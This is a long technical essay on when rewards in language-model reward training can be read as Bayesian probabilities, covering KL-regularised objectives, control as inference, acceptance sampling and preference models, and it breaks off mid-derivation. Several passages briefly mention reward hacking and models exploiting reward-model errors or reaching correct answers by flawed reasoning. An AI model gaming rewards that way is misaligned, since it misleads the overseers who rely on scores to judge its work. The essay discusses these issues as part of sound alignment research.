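# When it is legitimate to read rewards as probabilities in language model alignment

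## Reward models, reference models and the distribution they define

In language model training, a reward is a number that scores how good a response is. Many researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, read rewards as probabilities. They take the exponential of a response's reward to be the probability that the response is "optimal", and they describe training on rewards as Bayesian conditioning, the rule for revising probabilities after learning that an event has happened. In this view, the model before reward training provides the starting probabilities, the reward provides the evidence, and the trained model approximates the revised probabilities. This reading rests on a short theorem, which nobody disputes, and an interpretation of the theorem, which holds only for some rewards.

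### Language models and reward models

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and then gives a full stop 0.5, the two-token answer has a probability of 0.4. The notation π(y|x) stands for the probability of response y to prompt x. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response, and these probabilities sum to one.

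Training on rewards starts from a model that can already write, the reference model π0. Developers usually make it by fine-tuning a general model on examples of good answers. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x,y). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained their reward model on human choices, because people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text, and the researchers fitted the reward model so that the chosen continuation would tend to score highest. They then shifted and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own responses, so a score of 2 means only that a response scored two standard deviations above the reference model's average.

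Language models are usually trained to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model π0. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the reward alone would produce a model that puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Real reward models are also imperfect, and a model trained only to maximise the learned reward may exploit their errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for keeping the trained model near the reference model.

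### The KL-regularised objective

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ), summing over all responses y

The divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π0, averaged over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π0, and swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful continuations and steered its divergence from the reference model to 10. Its 24-token continuations were, on geometric average, e¹⁰ or about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model.

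Training on rewards then means looking for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

where E[·] is the average over responses drawn from π. This is the KL-regularised objective. The positive number β is the temperature, the weight on staying close to the reference model; a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while each token carries its own share of the penalty: β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, those shares add up to the log-ratio for the whole response.

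### The distribution that maximises it

The best π has an exact formula. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The distribution π* is called the tilted distribution. The divisor Z(x), called the partition function, is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses to the prompt x, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

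To see why π* is the optimum, take logarithms in its definition and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now substitute this into the objective. Both the reward and the KL penalty contain log π0, with opposite signs, so it cancels:

J(π) = β log Z(x) + β E[ log(π*/π0) − log(π/π0) ]

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β E[ log(π/π*) ]

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z(x). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the result for a wide class of distributions without calculus, using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The only condition is that Z(x) is finite, which is always true when there are finitely many responses or when the reward has an upper limit.

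The last line of the derivation identifies the optimum and also shows that any model π falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π‖π*), which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls the regret. Maximising penalised reward is therefore equivalent to imitating the tilted distribution π*, in the sense of minimising KL(π‖π*). Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that this holds even when the network cannot represent π* exactly. Among the distributions the network can express, the one with the highest penalised reward also has the smallest KL(π‖π*). *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same identity for whole sampled reasoning traces. Notation varies between papers. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* and the blog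 post *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, β multiplies the reward, so their β is 1/β here.

Ziegler and colleagues could check how close training came to π* in one experiment, because they had chosen the reward function themselves. They estimated the reward that the tilted distribution would earn by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the trained model still earned well below that estimate at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. The check was practical only at modest divergences. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it as requiring a lot of computation to estimate. So for most trained models, the formula for π* is known, but nobody has computed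 its values.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and let β = 1.

| Response | π0 | r | exp(r) | π0 × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

The fifth column sums to Z ≈ 2.79, and dividing by Z gives the last column. C goes from the least probable response to the most probable. A response gains probability only if its weight is above the average weight of 2.79. B's weight is 2.72, so its probability falls slightly, even though its reward is above the reference model's average of 0.7.

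Under π*, the average reward is about 1.35 and the divergence from π0 is about 0.32. The objective is therefore 1.35 − 0.32 ≈ 1.03, which equals log 2.79, as the derivation requires. Keeping π0 instead gives an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, for a total of 0.39. These totals are 0.33 and 0.64 below the maximum, which matches KL(π‖π*) calculated directly for each policy.

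The probabilities depend strongly on the temperature β. At β = 0.5 the probability of C rises to 0.80, and at β = 2 the three responses have nearly equal probabilities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. Published values of β can be much smaller. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for Reddit posts, and at that value one extra standard deviation of reward multiplies a response's weight by exp(1/0.03), about 300 trillion.

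### Where the formula came from

The tilted distribution is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. It entered control theory through the problem of steering noisy systems. Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005) showed that, for one class of these problems, the lowest achievable expected cost is −λ times the logarithm of a sum over all possible trajectories. Each trajectory is weighted by exp(−S/λ), where S is its cost and λ acts as a temperature. This is β log Z with costs in place of rewards. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) penalized the controller for its KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour, which made the best controls computable analytically. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart set out in 2010, is the special case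 of a uniform reference distribution, where the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness. A separate line of work had meanwhile recast control as inference. According to *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012), it began when Cooper and Shachter replaced the reward with an auxiliary random variable. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gave the two lines a common treatment. *Sequence Tutor*, by Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), applied KL control to networks that generate melodies and molecules, with the pretrained network as the "prior policy", and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to the language model GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues stated the tilted optimum without deriving it, and Korbak and colleagues supplied a proof three years later. Dymetman judges that language model researchers "largely rediscovered these results independently".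 In Kappen's problems, the noise in the system and the cost of control together fix λ, whereas Korbak and colleagues describe its counterpart in language model training, β, as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

### When the weight is a likelihood

Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of y on learning that an event E has happened:

P(y|E) = P(y) P(E|y) / P(E)

P(y) is the prior, P(E|y) is the likelihood, and the result is the posterior. Suppose a fact-checker passes the earlier responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Someone who learns only that the model's response passed should multiply the priors, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, by these likelihoods and divide each product by their total, 0.69. The posterior is 0.65 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.09 for C.

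The tilted distribution has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, with π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, and Z(x) in place of P(E). Korbak, Perez and Buckley take the match literally, defining E as the event that the response is optimal, and argue from it that Bayesian inference describes this kind of training better than reinforcement learning does.

The derivation works for any real-valued reward, whether or not r has anything to do with an event. If r is the number of words in a response, the objective still has a unique optimum, which reweights π0 by exp(length/β), but it would be odd to call this learning from evidence. The fact-checker's 0.9, however, can be wrong, and one could test it by having many fact-checkers look at A and counting how many pass it. Calling exp(r/β) a likelihood also makes a claim that can be wrong, and the theorem does not establish it.

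Taken literally, the claim fails in the worked example because C has a weight of 7.39 and no probability exceeds 1. Subtracting 2 from all three rewards fixes this by changing the weights to 0.14, 0.37 and 1. It leaves π* unchanged because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt does not affect the optimal distribution. But the same method would work equally well for word counts (given a limit on length), and it leaves unspecified which event has those probabilities.

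Almost any trained model matches the tilted form for some reward, so a match is not evidence for the claim either. For any target distribution p that is positive wherever π0 is, setting the reward to β log(p/π0) makes p the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to steer reward training to a distribution chosen in advance.

A reward computed from probabilities can still define a different distribution from the one conditioning gives. In their experiment with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier's log-odds that a review is positive, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that it is positive. At β = 1 the exponential of that reward is the odds, p/(1−p), while conditioning on "the review is positive" would weight each text by p. For two continuations that are equally likely under the reference model, with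 p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, conditioning favours the second by a factor of 1.1 and the tilted distribution favours it by a factor of 11. The two distributions would match if the reward were log p. Korbak, Perez and Buckley illustrate their reading with a reward of this form, the log-probability that a text is inoffensive.

So the claim has to be checked separately for each reward and β. It is true when some event has a probability, given the prompt and the response, that is proportional to exp(r/β), with the same constant of proportionality for every response to that prompt.

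## Exponentiated reward as the probability of an event

Researchers who read exp(r/β) as the probability of an event usually call that event "optimality". The idea comes from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing actions as conditioning. Levine gave the construction its standard form for robots and other agents that act step by step, and researchers later applied it to language models.

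### Levine's optimality variable

At each step t, an agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t, and the environment moves it to a new state with probability p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t). A complete run of states and actions is a trajectory τ. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable O_t to every step, where O_t = 1 means that the step is optimal, and sets

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

A step with a reward of 0 is then certain to be optimal, and a step with a reward of −1 is optimal with probability 0.37. Levine grants that this may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it by its consequences. For someone who learns that every step was optimal, Bayes' rule gives

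p(τ | all O_t = 1) ∝ [ p(s_1) Π p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ] × exp( Σ r(s_t,a_t) )

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The bracket is the probability of the environment's own moves, and the exponentials of the separate rewards multiply into the exponential of the total reward. If every action has a predictable result, the bracket is the same for all possible trajectories, so the trajectory with the highest total reward is the most probable. (If results are partly random, conditioning also changes the odds of the environment's moves, which makes the resulting behaviour too optimistic.)

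This gives probabilities for whole trajectories, but an agent has to pick one action at a time. Levine therefore works backwards from the last step, computing for each state and action the probability that all remaining steps are optimal. An action's posterior probability is its prior probability multiplied by this probability, then rescaled so the posterior probabilities of all actions in that state sum to one.

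Text generation fits the predictable case because the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and appending that token produces the next state. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses Levine's variable in this way. If the reward comes only at the end of the response, a single variable O is enough. If the reference model is the prior and O = 1 has probability exp(r/β) given the response, then the posterior given O = 1 is the tilted distribution.

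Levine's model has a uniform prior over actions, because one can move any other prior into the reward. For a language model, this means adding β log π0(y|x) to the reward and starting from a uniform distribution, which gives the same posterior. The tilted distribution therefore does not determine how to divide it into prior and evidence.

### Rewards above zero

The definition breaks down as soon as a reward is positive, since exp(r) then exceeds 1. Levine describes two repairs.

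One fix is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, as in the worked example. This requires the reward to have an upper limit. Subtracting this constant changes the probability of O but not the posterior. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) uses the subtraction for single steps and extends it to total future reward, whose maximum is "generally unknown".

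The other repair is to treat exp(r) as an unnormalised potential, a non-negative weight with no upper limit, instead of a probability. Levine does this and points out that one can then delete O from the model without changing any result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same alternative and describes the framework as inference in the sense of "computation, not statistical inference". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), by contrast, describes fine-tuning on a reward as "essentially a Bayesian inference problem", in which new evidence updates a distribution. The potential version counts against this view because it produces the same trained model without an event, so the formula alone is not enough to conclude that anyone has learned from evidence.

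The exponential is also only one of many possible functions. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) defines an optimality variable for language models whose probability is proportional to f(r), where f can be any non-negative function that never decreases. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) uses the logistic function σ, which always lies between 0 and 1 and so can be used as a probability without adjustment. In the worked example, the exponential gave A, B and C posterior probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, whereas σ(r) gives 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27. Both calculations condition on "the response is optimal", and the meaning of that phrase gives no reason to prefer either function.

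### An acceptance test for any reward

For any reward with an upper limit r_max, one can build an event that has exactly the required probability:

1. Draw a response y from the reference model.
2. Draw a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Accept the response if u is less than exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β).

Let O be the event that the response passes. Its probability given y is exp((r − r_max)/β) by construction, and the accepted responses follow the tilted distribution. Statisticians know the procedure as rejection sampling. For the worked example, with r_max = 2 and β = 1, a thousand draws give on average:

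| Response | Drawn | Chance of acceptance | Accepted | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.135 | 68 | 0.18 |
| B | 300 | 0.368 | 110 | 0.29 |
| C | 200 | 1.000 | 200 | 0.53 |

Developers run versions of this test. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled 64 candidate responses per prompt, applied an acceptance test with β = 0.5, and trained on pairs of the accepted responses. They could not compute r_max over all possible responses, so they estimated the acceptance probabilities from the 64 candidates. A response's chance of being "optimal" can therefore depend on which other responses are in its batch. Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe β as "how much we trust the reward model" and choose it by its results on validation data.

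*Ada-RS* (2026) includes a variant that standardises each reward within its group of samples and caps the acceptance probability at 1, so every response above the group's average passes. The cap changes the distribution of accepted responses. In a large group drawn from the worked example, with a temperature of 1, B and C would always pass and A would pass 41 per cent of the time. B would make up 43 per cent of accepted responses, more than any other response, although C has a higher reward.

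If a reward has an upper limit, exp(r/β) can always be read, up to a constant factor, as the probability that a response passes the acceptance test. This event is observable, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated because a random-number generator produces the event at exactly those rates. But the outcome of the test carries no information about the response beyond its reward.

### Conditions for a substantive reading

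Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, asked what Levine's variable and its probability represent. Their answer was to start from the event. A designer names something that should happen, such as a room being clean, and the reward is the logarithm of its probability. They learned these probabilities from examples of successful outcomes, so nobody had to invent a score. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) likewise replaces hand-made rewards with a desired outcome. On this substantive reading, exp(r/β) is a claim about the world and can be false. It holds under six conditions:

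1. Someone can name the event and check whether it happened, at least in a sample of cases, without consulting the reward.
2. The probabilities match frequencies: of the responses that get a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent succeed.
3. The offset is known, meaning the constant to subtract from the rewards so that their exponentials are probabilities.
4. Each piece of evidence counts once. Doubling a log-probability turns p into p², which is correct for two independent successes and wrong for one.
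5. Chance outcomes keep their true probabilities, so that conditioning changes only the model's choices.
6. Two rewards add up only if their events are independent once the response is fixed.

The agent need not observe the event. Fu and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot never gets direct confirmation that a room is clean and has to rely on an estimate. But someone must be able to check that estimate. A check on the reference model's responses also covers the exact tilted distribution, because tilting reweights responses by score alone and so keeps the mix of responses at each score. A trained network that only approximates the tilted distribution can change that mix, for example by finding responses that score well for bad reasons. The highest scores are also rare in the reference model's output, which leaves few cases to check.

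The offset cancels when one conditions on a single prompt, but it matters when comparing the chance of success between prompts, or when a function other than the exponential converts reward to probability. For example, subtracting 2 from all three rewards in the worked example changes the logistic posterior from 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27 to 0.25, 0.34 and 0.42, so C goes from the least probable response to the most probable.

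Adding rewards is so common that it is easy to overlook the independence it assumes. Suppose two fact-checkers each pass A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.3. If they work independently, both pass A with probability 0.81 and C with probability 0.09, a ratio of 9 to 1. If they consult the same encyclopedia and always agree, the probabilities that both pass A and C are still 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3 to 1, so adding the two log-probabilities overstates the evidence. Giving each a weight of one half would correct this. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models with such adjustable weights. On visual question answering and mathematical reasoning, calibrating the weights reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

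Fu and colleagues show that adding an event's log-probabilities over time represents the goal of having the event happen at every step, which suits a task like balancing a unicycle. Reaching a destination needs to happen only once, so it requires a different formula. For example, if an event has an independent probability of 0.5 at each of two steps, it happens both times with probability 0.25 and at least once with probability 0.75.

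### A test suite, a preference score and a bill

Unit tests, small programs that check whether other code gives the right outputs, come closest to meeting the conditions. The event is "the program passes". Anyone can check it, and for an ordinary deterministic program its probability is either 1 or 0. Singh and colleagues used such automatic checks for code and mathematics. They sampled many solutions, kept the ones that passed, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the cycle. Their f is the identity function, so the target of each round is the current model conditioned on passing. Repetition does no harm in principle, because squaring a probability of 1 or 0 leaves it unchanged.

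If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the usual training formula makes passing programs more likely but does not rule out failing ones. Suppose 10 per cent of the reference model's programs pass. At β = 1, a failing program still has exp(−1) = 0.37 times the weight of a passing one, and only 23 per cent of programs drawn from the tilted distribution pass. At β = 0.1, 99.96 per cent pass. Exact conditioning requires the log-probability of passing as the reward, which is 0 for a pass and minus infinity for a fail. Using the share of tests passed as the reward is even less accurate, because a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 but has zero probability of passing all ten.

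Even a perfect measure of the test result measures only that result. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues showed the model the correct answer while it wrote its solution, which substantially increased the number of solutions that reached the right answer by incorrect reasoning. Those solutions satisfy "the final answer is correct" but not "the solution is correct".

A learned preference score also corresponds to a specific event, but its exponential is not that event's probability. Liu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. They defined a response's reward as the log-odds that it beats a baseline response drawn at random from the reference model. The probability of winning is σ(r), and exp(r) is the odds, as with the sentiment reward of Ziegler and colleagues. If two responses beat the baseline with probabilities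 0.5 and 0.8, conditioning on a win multiplies the better one's probability relative to the other by 1.6, while the tilted distribution multiplies it by 16 at the β = 0.5 that Liu and colleagues used. The reward's offset depends on which baseline was drawn. Their preference model picked the preferred response in 73 per cent of validation pairs for summaries and 70 per cent for assistant replies, but these accuracies do not show whether the model is calibrated, for example whether responses given an 80 per cent chance of winning are preferred 80 per cent of the time.

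When the reward is a monetary cost, it is hard to find an event whose probability is the exponentiated reward. Suppose the reward is minus the cost, in dollars, of carrying out a plan that the model proposes. Costs are never negative, so exp(−cost/β) always lies between 0 and 1, like a probability. But it depends on β, an amount of money that the cost of the plan does not determine. A suitable event would be "the budget covers the cost", if the budget is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with an average of β. With an average of $50, the budget covers a $10 plan with probability 0.82 and a $100 plan with probability 0.14. A finance department could compare these figures with past budgets. If the budget is actually fixed at $60, the correct probabilities are 1 and 0.

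### Conditioning on success is not the same as pursuing it

Meeting all six conditions does not settle whether anyone should act on the posterior. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, discuss two friends, Alice and Bob, who want to meet but cannot phone each other. Each goes to the first of two bars on 55 per cent of evenings and to the second on 45 per cent. Given that they met, the probability that they were at the first bar is 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or 60 per cent. This correctly describes the evenings on which they met, but it is poor advice for Alice. She would meet Bob on 51 per cent of evenings if she went to the first bar 60 per cent of the time, and on 55 per cent if she always went there. Tolpin and Dobkin trace the mistake to conditioning on a future event as if Alice had already observed it.

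The same gap appears in language models. The fact-checker of the previous section passes 69 per cent of the reference model's responses. Conditioning on a pass raises this to 77 per cent, but always answering A would raise it to 90 per cent. Conditioning describes the full variety of successful responses, which a developer may want, but getting the highest pass rate requires a different objective.

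Tolpin and Dobkin also doubt that a desire, as opposed to a future event, has a probability. They propose instead to measure how much Alice wants to meet Bob by how often she would choose his bar if she knew where he was going and had no other reason to prefer either bar. If she would choose it 90 per cent of the time, her reward for meeting him is the log-odds, log 9 ≈ 2.2. Exponentiated rewards then describe how often someone makes a choice, which an observer could count. On this account, Alice's varied choices are what she prefers, so maximising her reward would misrepresent her.

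### Whether the posterior is a belief about optimality

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object to calling the event "this action is optimal". That phrase already means that no other action has a higher expected reward. An agent that does not yet know its environment can have a genuine probability for this, based on the data it has gathered. They argue that the posterior in control as inference is generally not closely related to that probability.

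Their example has N actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 either always pays +2 or always pays −2, and the agent initially assigns each case probability 0.5. The remaining actions all pay 0.999. Actions 1 and 2 are therefore each optimal with probability 0.5, and none of the others can be optimal because action 1 always pays more. Over a long run, the sensible plan is to try action 2 once and then keep choosing whichever of the two is better.

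Exponentiated rewards give a different result, because the expected reward of action 2 is 0, the average of +2 and −2. With 100 actions, a uniform prior and a temperature of 1, action 2 gets a "probability of optimality" of 0.4 per cent, while the 98 actions that cannot be optimal share 98.6 per cent. Lowering the temperature reduces action 2's probability further. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared methods by regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. The ideal plan loses 1.5 on average, because it loses 3 in the half of cases where action 2 turns out badly and nothing otherwise. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and acts optimally for it, loses 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm built on exponentiated rewards, grows at least in proportion to N, the number of actions.

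Even when the rewards are known, exp(r/β) does not describe the event that a response is the best. In the worked example, C is known to have the highest reward, so the probability that C is the best response is 1. The tilted distribution still gives A a probability of 0.18.

### A stricter definition of optimality

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines the event using the unknown optimal policy, which picks the best action in every state of the true environment. A state counts as optimal at the first step if the agent starts there. At a later step, it counts as optimal if the agent reaches it by taking an optimal action from an optimal state. A state and an action are jointly optimal if the state is optimal and the action is the best one there. The agent's uncertainty about the environment gives this joint event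 a posterior probability, whose definition involves no exponential or temperature.

Their chain example shows why the requirement about earlier steps matters. An agent starts at the left end of a chain of L states. At each state it can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave for a reward of zero. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent finds out which only by getting there. Moving right all the way is optimal if the last reward is +1, and leaving at once is optimal if it is −1.

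| How the agent chooses | Chance of moving right at the start | Chance of moving right later | Expected attempts to reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | grows at least as fast as 2^L |
| Probability that the action is best in this state | 0.5 | 0.5 | grows at least as fast as 2^L |
| The same, given that all earlier actions were optimal | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ideal plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |

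With 21 states, an agent that moves right with probability 0.5 at each step completes the 20 moves about once in a million attempts. Moving right and then turning back is never optimal in either environment. Conditioning on the earlier actions rules this out, because a first move to the right is optimal only if the last state gives a reward of +1.

The definition gives the event an accurate name and makes choices at different steps consistent with one another. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that an agent acting on this probability explores efficiently, and that Thompson sampling matches it on average. Computing the probability exactly is infeasible for most problems, so they approximate it by solving an optimisation problem. In tests on 57 Atari games, a simplified version of their method matched the peak score of a comparable agent in about half as much play.

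The probability that a response is optimal is not always a good guide to what a language model should answer. Suppose developers are unsure which of two reward functions is right and think them equally likely. One scores the responses A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other scores them at 0, 9 and 10. B is not the best response under either function, so its probability of being optimal is 0, but it has the highest expected reward, 9 against 5 for A and C. Trying A or C makes sense for an agent that will learn from the result and choose again, but B is better if nobody learns from the answer.

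### What defenders can reply

Defenders of control as inference can keep the method without treating O as a real event, because its practical benefits don't depend on that interpretation. Even O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that its probabilities can serve as "dummy variables" in a calculation, and that its algorithms perform very well where exploration is not the main difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two practical benefits: the approach can learn from data that a different policy collected, and it makes many inference methods available. But Korbak and colleagues can't easily adopt this reply, because they describe the reward function as providing evidence that updates a prior language model, and a dummy variable is not evidence.

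They can also say that the bandit example is irrelevant to language models, because the agent in it does not know the reward for action 2 until it tries it, whereas a developer can run the reward model on any response. This is a good answer for the computed score, but it does not address uncertainty about whether the score is right. exp(r/β) leaves out that uncertainty, just as it left out the uncertainty about action 2.

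The most constructive reply is to include uncertainty in the model, as O'Donoghue and colleagues do with K-learning. Their method averages the exponentiated reward over the agent's beliefs instead of exponentiating the average reward. Action 2 then gets a weight of (exp(2/β) + exp(−2/β))/2. With 100 actions and a temperature of 0.1, K-learning picks action 2 with probability 99 per cent, while the original method picks it about once in two million tries. K-learning does better because it favours the best possible outcome, which helps here because one trial reveals the truth. *EUBRL* (2025) keeps the optimality variable and adds a second yes-or-no variable for uncertainty, which directs the agent towards what it is most uncertain about.

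Piray's experiments illustrate why including uncertainty is not enough if the link from reward to probability is badly chosen. An agent repeatedly picks one of four options whose values drift over time, and it sees only noisy payoffs. Piray derived one decision rule from the logistic function and another from the exponential, and ran each 1,000 times for 200 steps. With a mix of drift and noise levels, regret was 39 for the logistic rule, 59 for a rule that never explores, and 164 for the exponential rule. The exponential rule also did worse than never exploring when noise dominated and when drift dominated. Under the exponential, the noise in future payoffs contributes only a constant factor to the probability of optimality, which cancels when the posterior is normalised. The rule therefore does not distinguish an option worth investigating from one whose payoffs are just noisy.

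## What preference comparisons say about probability

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The resulting scores are therefore tied to observable choices between two responses, but conditioning a language model requires a probability for each response separately. Deriving those probabilities from comparisons requires a further assumption, and assumptions that fit the same comparisons equally well can lead to very different trained models.

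### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers response y1 to response y2 as

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

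The model makes testable predictions. Suppose raters prefer response D to E 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and E to F 75 per cent of the time, which is 3 to 1. Score gaps add, so odds multiply, and the model predicts that raters will prefer D to F with odds of 12 to 1, or 92.3 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model, an alternative from psychology that replaces σ with the cumulative normal distribution, predicts 93.5 per cent. Distinguishing the two models would take about 2,000 comparisons of D with F alone.

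*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward model training with a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots. The leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, or more than 26,000 per model on average. In reward model training, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to predict its score from features it shares with other responses. A realistic test of calibration therefore pools many new pairs with similar predicted preference rates.

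A reward model that passes this test still does not give a probability for any single response. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so the data cannot determine whether a response should score 1 or 6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score has "no intrinsic probabilistic meaning" and that using it as a measure of confidence requires an additional calibration step.

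### The exponential as a strength

One way to interpret a single score is to define a response's strength as s = exp(r). The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(y1 preferred to y2) = s1 / (s1 + s2)

If two responses have strengths of 9 and 1, raters choose the stronger one nine times in ten. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce extended this rule to longer lists, where the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options.

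If Luce's rule holds, exp(r) is proportional to the probability that a rater would pick the response from a list of all possible responses. If we draw a response from the reference model, ask a rater to choose independently from the full list, and keep the draw only when the two match, the kept responses follow the tilted distribution with β = 1.

No rater could read such a list, and Luce's rule gives strange results when options resemble each other. Suppose half of raters prefer D to E. If raters are then also offered a paraphrase of D that everyone considers exactly as good, the rule gives each of the three responses a third of the choices. D's content rises from half of the choices to two-thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. It seems more likely that D and its paraphrase would share the original half. Pairwise data would not reveal the problem, because every pair splits 50–50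 whichever way raters choose among the three. This matters for language models because almost any answer has thousands of paraphrases.

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) aim to train a model whose response probabilities are proportional to the strengths, with no factor for the reference model. They call such a model "BT-optimal". If it gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, raters should prefer the first to the second two-thirds of the time and the first to the third six times in seven. In a small experiment with these numbers and only a weak pull towards the reference model, their method recovered all three probabilities. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, put nearly all the probability on the most popular response.

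Whether the model should match the strengths depends on why raters differ. If the least popular answer is better for some people, giving it a tenth of the time preserves some variety. If raters chose it by mistake, the trained model will reproduce their mistakes.

### The reward as log-odds of success

The same comparisons support another reading. Suppose each response either succeeds or fails by the rater's standard, independently of the other, with probabilities p1 and p2. Consider only the cases in which exactly one succeeds. The probability that only y1 succeeds is p1(1 − p2), and the probability that only y2 succeeds is p2(1 − p1). Among these cases, y1 wins at a rate of

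p1(1 − p2) / [ p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1) ] = σ( logit p1 − logit p2 )

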